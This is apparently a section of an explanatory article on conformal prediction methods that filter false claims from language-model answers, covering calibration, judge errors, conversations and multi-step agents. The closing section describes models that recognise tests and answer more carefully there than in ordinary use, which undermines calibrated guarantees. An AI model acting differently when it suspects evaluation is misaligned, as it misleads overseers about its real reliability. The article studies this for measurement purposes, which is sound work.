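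Rubin-Toles and colleagues calibrated with the cheaper labels on MATH problems and tested the results against direct human judgements. Coverage stayed within the theoretical limits. At 90% coherent factuality, the method kept close to 80% of the claims, and at 85% it kept nearly 90%. The older filter missed the target under the stricter definition.

A filtered answer can be free of errors without solving the problem. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free filtered answers still contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the older filter.

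A model can also start a second attempt from its filtered answer. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the model its filtered solution and asked it to fill in the gaps. The model's original error rate was 28%.

| α used for filtering | Error rate after completing independently filtered solutions | Error rate after completing coherently filtered solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 10% |
| 10% | 17% | 11% |
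| 15% | 19% | 14% |

The conformal guarantee doesn't cover these completed solutions, because the model added new text after the filtering.

The graphs are the method's weak point. GPT-4o drew them, but it had trouble with long solutions and produced meaningless graphs for biographies, whose claims have no natural order of dependence. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) applies conformal prediction to scientific writing that a model itself corrects, and it also notes that the true dependencies may be unavailable in practice.

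### Stopping during generation

These filters run only after the model has finished its answer. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that checks the reasoning as the model writes it. After each step, a small neural network estimates the risk that the reasoning so far contains an error. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system stops and returns the reasoning up to the previous step.

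For each calibration problem with a false step, Wang and colleagues record the risk score when the first false step appears. They set the threshold low enough that a new problem's first false step has at most an α chance of scoring at or below it. The proof requires that the score never falls as the reasoning gets longer, since otherwise a later, flawed version could score lower than an earlier one, so they add a fixed penalty for each step. They can't calculate a penalty large enough for every possible problem, so they estimate it from the calibration data.

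The method can aim to guarantee, with probability at least 1 − α, either that the output contains no false steps or that it contains every correct step, possibly along with some false ones. The table gives average results over 100 random splits at a 90% target. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the third dataset tests world knowledge.

| Dataset | Outputs with no false steps | Share of steps kept | Outputs with every correct step | Share of steps removed |
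|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 90.8% | 35% | 89.4% | 7% |
| GSM8K | 92.1% | 27% | 90.2% | 4% |
| World knowledge | 89.9% | 25% | 90.0% | 10% |

Excluding false steps removed about two thirds to three quarters of the reasoning, partly because stopping at the first suspicious step discards everything after it. When every correct step had to be kept, little could be removed.

Wang and colleagues also used the threshold to decide when a model should rewrite its current step and continue. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, rewriting corrected 43% of the wrong answers and made 16% of the correct ones wrong. Filtering after generation corrected 12% and made 70% wrong. Across three small models and two datasets, the share that rewriting corrected exceeded the share it made wrong by an average of 18.77 percentage points.

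The paper calls this an 18.77% improvement in accuracy, but the two shares refer to different groups of answers. If 80% of a model's original answers are right, correcting 43% of the wrong ones adds 8.6 points to its accuracy, while making 16% of the right ones wrong removes about 13, so accuracy falls by about 4 points. At these rates, rewriting improves accuracy only if fewer than about 73% of the original answers are right.

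### Training the score

A filter that relies on how often a claim reappears in the model's other answers can remove true claims and keep false ones. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) describes a correct 12-step solution that used a valid but uncommon technique. Key steps never appeared in the model's other solutions, so the filter removed all 12. In another solution, the filter kept a false claim that appeared in all five of the other answers.

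Hittesdorf and colleagues instead train a score that combines up to 30 features of a claim, including its frequency, position and connections in the graph. A filter's yes-or-no decisions don't show which small changes to the score would help, so the researchers replace them with smooth approximations during training. They adjust the score to keep as many true claims as possible after calibration. On new answers, the filter goes back to yes-or-no decisions, so the guarantee still holds.

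They tested this on GPT-5-mini's solutions to 202 MATH problems. The solutions had 7.3 claims on average, and 81% contained no errors before filtering.

| Target | Coverage, frequency score | Claims kept, frequency score | Coverage, trained score | Claims kept, trained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.7% | 3.3 | 89.6% | 6.0 |
| 95% | 94.9% | 1.4 | 95.6% | 2.3 |
| 97% | 97.1% | 0.7 | 96.6% | 1.8 |

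The trained score kept many more claims, but both filters removed most claims at strict targets. At 95%, even the trained score kept less than a third of them, although four in five solutions were entirely correct before filtering. At 98% and above, the filter removed everything because too few calibration problems contained errors to estimate the threshold reliably.

The gains were smaller on FELM, a dataset of 710 problems with shorter chains of reasoning. At the 95% target, the trained score kept 46% of claims and the frequency score kept 42%. At the 92% target, the frequency score kept more claims (61% versus 53%), but its coverage was about 1.5 percentage points lower.

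The training objective mattered more than the extra features. A standard classifier trained on the same features to recognise true claims kept almost no claims at strict targets. Giving one false claim a very high score can raise the lowest safe cut-off for the whole answer, so a scoring method can be right about most claims and still filter poorly.

### Use in practice

The published evidence for these designs comes from benchmark tests, and none of the papers discussed here describes a deployed system that uses them. Claim filtering would also make such a system more expensive to run. With the frequency score, each answer requires generating five more for comparison, plus model calls to split the text, match the claims and merge the remaining ones.

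## What do the guarantees for language models leave uncovered?

Claim filtering has only a marginal guarantee, so the share of answers without false claims can be much lower for some kinds of prompt than for others.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tested this on biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. They grouped the people by how often readers had viewed their pages in one month. With a single cut-off for everyone, the filter failed considerably more often for obscure people, who probably appear less in the model's training data. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, found that at an 80% target, 85% of the filtered biographies of people with the most viewed pages contained no false claims, compared with 74%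 for those with the least viewed.

Cherian and colleagues fixed this with the quantile regression used for overlapping groups, which let the cut-off depend on page views. Coverage was then close to the target at every level of popularity, because the filter kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones. But they counted a biography as acceptable if it had up to three false claims. When they allowed none and still tried to keep most of the text, they could rarely state a probability above 50% that a filtered biography met this standard.

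### Stating a lower probability

A strict target can also cause a filter to remove nearly all of an answer. Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often a person needs a shingles vaccine. At a fixed 90% level, the older filter removed almost the whole answer. Their *level-adaptive* method kept almost all of it, but the stated probability that the remaining text contained no false claims was only 63%.

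The method chooses a different error rate for each answer:

1. Filter a set of held-out answers at many error rates. For each answer, record the smallest rate at which at least 70% of the claims survive.
2. Fit a regression that predicts this rate from features such as the length of the prompt and the answer. Keep the predictions between 10% and 50%.
3. Fit the cut-offs on separate calibration data, using each case's predicted error rate in place of a single α.
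4. Filter a new answer at its predicted rate, and show the user the matching probability.

This is useful only if the stated probabilities are accurate. Suppose the system states a 60% probability of no false claims for half of its answers and 90% for the other half, but 75% of the answers in each half have no false claims. The stated probabilities are correct on average, but too low for the first half and too high for the second. Cherian and colleagues prevent this by treating bands of stated probability as groups in the regression. Among answers with a stated probability between 70% and 80%, the share without false claims then equals the average stated probability. The same can hold within each listed topic.

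On medical questions, the stated probabilities that an answer contained no false claims ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the measured rates. But when the stated probability is 63%, more than a third of such answers contain a false claim. The user gets a longer answer and an accurate warning, but the answer is no more reliable. Noh and colleagues consider varying error rates unsuitable for medicine and law, where they think users need a fixed guarantee.

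### Better scores and cut-offs

A better confidence score lets the filter keep more text at the same error rate. Cherian and colleagues combined four scores: how often a claim recurs in other answers, its position in the text, the probability the model reports for it, and the probability the model assigns to the word "true" when prompted about the claim. They weighted the scores to keep as many claims as possible after calibration. At a 90% target on medical questions, the combined score kept 39% of claims, compared with 24% for the recurrence score alone.

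Noh and colleagues instead ask three language models how likely each claim is to be true, and take a weighted average. They then multiply these probabilities together, starting with the highest, and stop before the claim that would take the product below a cut-off. If the probabilities are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.80, the products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.73, so a cut-off of 0.90 keeps three claims. They calibrate a separate cut-off for each group of prompts. The table gives the share of claims each method kept at a 90% target in their tests.

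| Method | Medical questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | 2% | 1% |
| Cherian and colleagues, fixed level | 31% | 11% |
| Noh and colleagues | 50% | 25% |

The size of the improvement depends on how the researchers set up the older methods. The recurrence score had kept 24% of claims in Cherian and colleagues' own test on the same medical benchmark.

Users may not know which groups to list. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* instead trains a small neural network to predict how strict the cut-off should be for each prompt. The network uses the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An ordinary conformal step then restores marginal coverage. With Google's Gemma 3 model and an 80% target, a single cut-off gave 65% coverage for answers about artworks and 88% for films. The adaptive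 method gave 81% for artworks and 80% for films by removing more claims about artworks and fewer about films, but it still deleted about four fifths of all correct claims.

Sets of sampled answers have the same problem, since a set is more likely to lack a correct answer when the question is hard. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, let the threshold depend on a question's estimated difficulty. They sampled five answers to each school mathematics problem and set a coverage target of 95%. Coverage in the worst of five difficulty groups rose from 80% to 88%, and the average set shrank from 4.7 answers to 2.4. But on this task the conformal sets added little to a good, separate scoring model, since returning only the answer that model rated best gave 96% coverage overall and 87% in the worst group.

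### Empty answers

An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so a filter can reach its target by deleting everything. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* proposes measures that expose this. Suppose a filter processes 100 answers and leaves 60 empty. Of the other 40, 30 contain no false claims, so 90 of the 100 count as correct. But only 20 of the 100 contain enough correct information to answer the question, down from 80 before filtering.

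| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Answers without false claims, including empty ones | 90% |
| Non-empty rate | Answers with at least one claim left | 40% |
| Non-vacuous factuality | Non-empty answers without false claims | 75% |
| Sufficient correctness | Answers with enough correct information | 20% |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | Answers that still have enough, among those that had enough before | 25% |

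The conformal guarantee applies only to the first row. The last row isolates the filter's effect, because a filter cannot add information that the model left out.

The researchers gave models a reference text to answer from and tested them on biographies, mathematics problems and questions typed into Google. At strict targets, every scoring method kept few of the true claims. Using a larger model to score the claims did not reliably help. In one family of models, the version with 0.6 billion parameters preserved useful answers as well as the one with 32 billion.

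Using a more accurate model to write the answers should help more, because the cut-off falls to zero once enough calibration answers contain no false claims. Most of these experiments used small or old models, so answers from the best current models would probably lose less text at the same target. Raising the target from 90% to 99% could still remove much of the text.

### Mismatched calibration data

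The guarantee also requires calibration answers that are exchangeable with the new ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* tested what happens when they are not, by calibrating filters for smaller models on answers that GPT-4 had written and people had checked. Factuality often fell below the target, especially when the target was strict or the questions were mathematics problems. With one model, some filters that scored whether the reference text entails each claim still met the target, but only by discarding many true claims. With other models, these filters also missed the target. The researchers conclude that users must calibrate with the same answering and scoring models they will deploy.

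Coverage can also fall below the target when the questions change. Noh and colleagues calibrated on medical questions that the model tended to answer well and tested on harder ones. At an 80% target, coverage was between 65% and 77% in their three risk groups. Reweighting the calibration cases, as is done for a change in inputs, brought coverage to between 75% and 84%.

In a harsher test in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, a language model rewrote 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the answers as plausible errors, trying again until it judged that it could have made the error itself. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose.

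The drop is steep because one missed error makes the whole answer count as false. Suppose a filter catches each inserted error 80% of the time, independently. If three of an answer's 12 claims are inserted errors, the filter catches all three only 51% of the time.

The researchers then added false claims to the calibration data too. When the share of false claims was at least as high as in the test data, factuality returned to the target, but the filter left many more answers empty. When they underestimated the share, factuality stayed below the target. A user who doesn't know how many errors to expect must therefore choose between a filter that may miss the target and one that may delete nearly everything. The researchers designed the inserted errors to be hard to detect, so the test shows how the method can fail but doesn't measure how often it would fail on ordinary answers.

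### Who decides what is true?

Calibration needs a label for every claim, and the guarantee applies to those labels. If a judge overlooks a false claim, the filter treats it as true. Suppose the judge finds no false claims in 90% of filtered answers, but some of these contain one that the judge missed. If those make up 8% of all filtered answers, only 82% contain no false claims.

Most of the experiments above used language models as judges because human checking is expensive. In Cherian and colleagues' medical experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and also judged whether each claim agreed with a reference answer. Another language model had written many of those reference answers. The study of prompt-adaptive cut-offs used GPT-4o as the judge and compared its judgments with people's on only 40 claims. They mostly agreed, and most of the disagreements were over correct claims that GPT-4o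 had marked as wrong.

Human labellers also disagree with one another. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, two graduate students labelled the same 200 claims from biographies and agreed on 73% of them. GPT-5-nano, the judge model, agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77%. The researchers take this as support for using the model, but it also means that the labels are uncertain whoever provides them. If disagreements were independent across claims, the two students would agree on every claim in a five-claim answer only 21% of the time.

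Random labelling mistakes mainly make the filter too strict, because a true claim with high confidence pushes the cut-off up when it is wrongly marked as false. *IntroConformal* (2026) shows this for a model that describes images. Flipping 15% of the calibration labels at random raised the share of cases in which the system declined to answer from 25% to 77%, and reduced the actual error rate from 5.4% to below 0.1%. A consistent bias can make the filter too lenient. If the judge shares the model's errors and marks its confident falsehoods as true, the cut-off will be too low.

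One repair is to measure the judge's mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates from a small set of trusted labels how often a judge accepts true and false answers, and builds these rates into a statistical test. The basic correction is simple. Let q be the share of answers the judge accepts, t the share it accepts among correct answers, and f the share it accepts among incorrect ones. The true share of correct answers is then

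(q − f)/(t − f).

With q = 90%, t = 98% and f = 50%, this is 83%. The correction fails if the judge's error rates in use differ from those on the trusted sample. It also becomes very uncertain when t and f are close, because the judge then barely distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Omissions and harm

Even if every label is correct, an answer can mislead without making a false claim. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual tests of correctness, such as whether a reference entails the answer, may accept incomplete or misleading answers.

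Filtering can cause such omissions. Noh and colleagues give the example of an answer that compares two drugs, amitriptyline and alprazolam, and includes the true claim that alprazolam is more likely to cause dependence. If a filter deleted that warning and kept the claims about what alprazolam treats, the answer would still count as correct, but a patient could be worse off for reading it.

Cherian and colleagues' theorem also covers some other kinds of harm, provided that an empty answer has no loss and deleting claims never increases the loss. Toxic content meets both conditions, because an empty answer contains none and deleting claims cannot add any. The theorem does not cover the harm from a missing warning, because deleting a warning can increase the loss. A user could instead test each cut-off with Learn then Test, which allows losses that rise and fall as the cut-off changes. The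 labels would then have to record missing warnings as well as false claims.

A guarantee of truth also does nothing to prevent harm from true information, such as accurate instructions for making a weapon.

### New versions and long conversations

For single questions, the guarantees require whole cases to be exchangeable, where a case consists of a prompt, the current model's answer, the scores and the labels. A company that replaces its model needs new calibration data, because the new version makes different errors. The calibration prompts also have to resemble those that users currently send. Cherian and colleagues list changes in user behaviour as a limitation of their method.

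The turns of a conversation are not exchangeable. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) notes that a model's reply depends on everything said before it, and that the user's next message depends on that reply. A thousand turns therefore carry less information than a thousand separate cases. If they come from 50 conversations of 20 turns, and errors in any two turns of the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3, they estimate the average error rate only about as precisely as 150 independent turns would.

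The natural solution is to treat each conversation as one case. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) does this for a system that predicts speakers' emotions and can decline to predict. Each conversation's loss is the error rate among the predictions the system made in it, and conformal risk control limits the average loss. Treating each conversation as one case leaves far fewer cases for calibration. One dataset had only 68 usable two-person conversations, so the estimates were imprecise.

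An average over conversations can also hide errors in long ones. Suppose nine conversations have two predictions each, all correct, and a tenth has 100, all wrong. The average loss is 10%, but 85% of the predictions are wrong.

Filtering also changes the conversation. A user who receives a shortened answer may ask a follow-up question that the full answer would have made unnecessary. To keep the cases exchangeable, whoever calibrates the filter would have to record the calibration conversations with the filter already running at the cut-off it will use. Changing the cut-off changes the conversations again, as it changed borrowers' debts in the lending example.

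### Agents that take many steps

An *agent* is a language model that acts over many steps, such as searching the web, running programs and sending messages. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) observes that one failed step often ruins the whole task. With the union bound, a 95% guarantee for a 50-step task requires an error rate of at most 0.1% at each step, which requires at least 999 calibration cases.

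Standard conformal methods do not directly cover the sequence of steps an agent takes, because the steps are not exchangeable, and more calibration data for single steps does not fix this. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent's early decisions change the situations it meets later, and that it may be impossible to tell whether a step was right until the task is over. Accurate confidence at each step therefore doesn't guarantee accurate confidence about the whole task.

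For an agent, the exchangeable unit would have to be a complete run of a task, with the same agent, tools and working environment. The user could give each run a single score, and *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* considers three: the agent's confidence at the last step, its average confidence and its lowest confidence at any step. Calibrating on such a score at 95% requires at least 19 completed and checked runs, and many more for a precise threshold. This is expensive if each run takes hours and an expert has to check it. A score for the complete run also comes too late to stop the agent from sending messages or deleting files during that run.

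Wang and colleagues' method for stopping a chain of reasoning could be adapted to provide an earlier check. The user would calibrate its threshold on complete runs, using each failed run's highest risk score up to and including its first bad step. The agent would have to wait for each score before acting. Since stopping doesn't change any earlier step, the new run would remain exchangeable with the calibration runs up to that point. The guarantee would end there. If a person corrected the agent and let it continue, covering the remaining steps would require calibration runs with similar corrections.

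### Models that recognise tests

Calibration data often come from tests, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators have found that some recent models write that they suspect they are being tested. A threshold calibrated on tests that the model recognised may fail in ordinary use, though this is inferred from such findings and has not been measured.

Suppose a model answers more carefully in tests than in ordinary use, and 92% of its test answers contain no false claims. With a 90% target and plenty of calibration data from those tests, the cut-off is zero, so the filter deletes nothing. If only 75% of the model's answers in ordinary use are free of false claims, coverage there is 75%, which is below the target.

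One way to avoid this is to let the model answer ordinary requests, then label a random sample of its answers for calibration. The model could not treat the calibration cases differently, because nobody would have chosen them yet when it answered. This would also match the calibration data to current users and the current model version. But it would require access to users' conversations and a way to check claims that may have no reference text.
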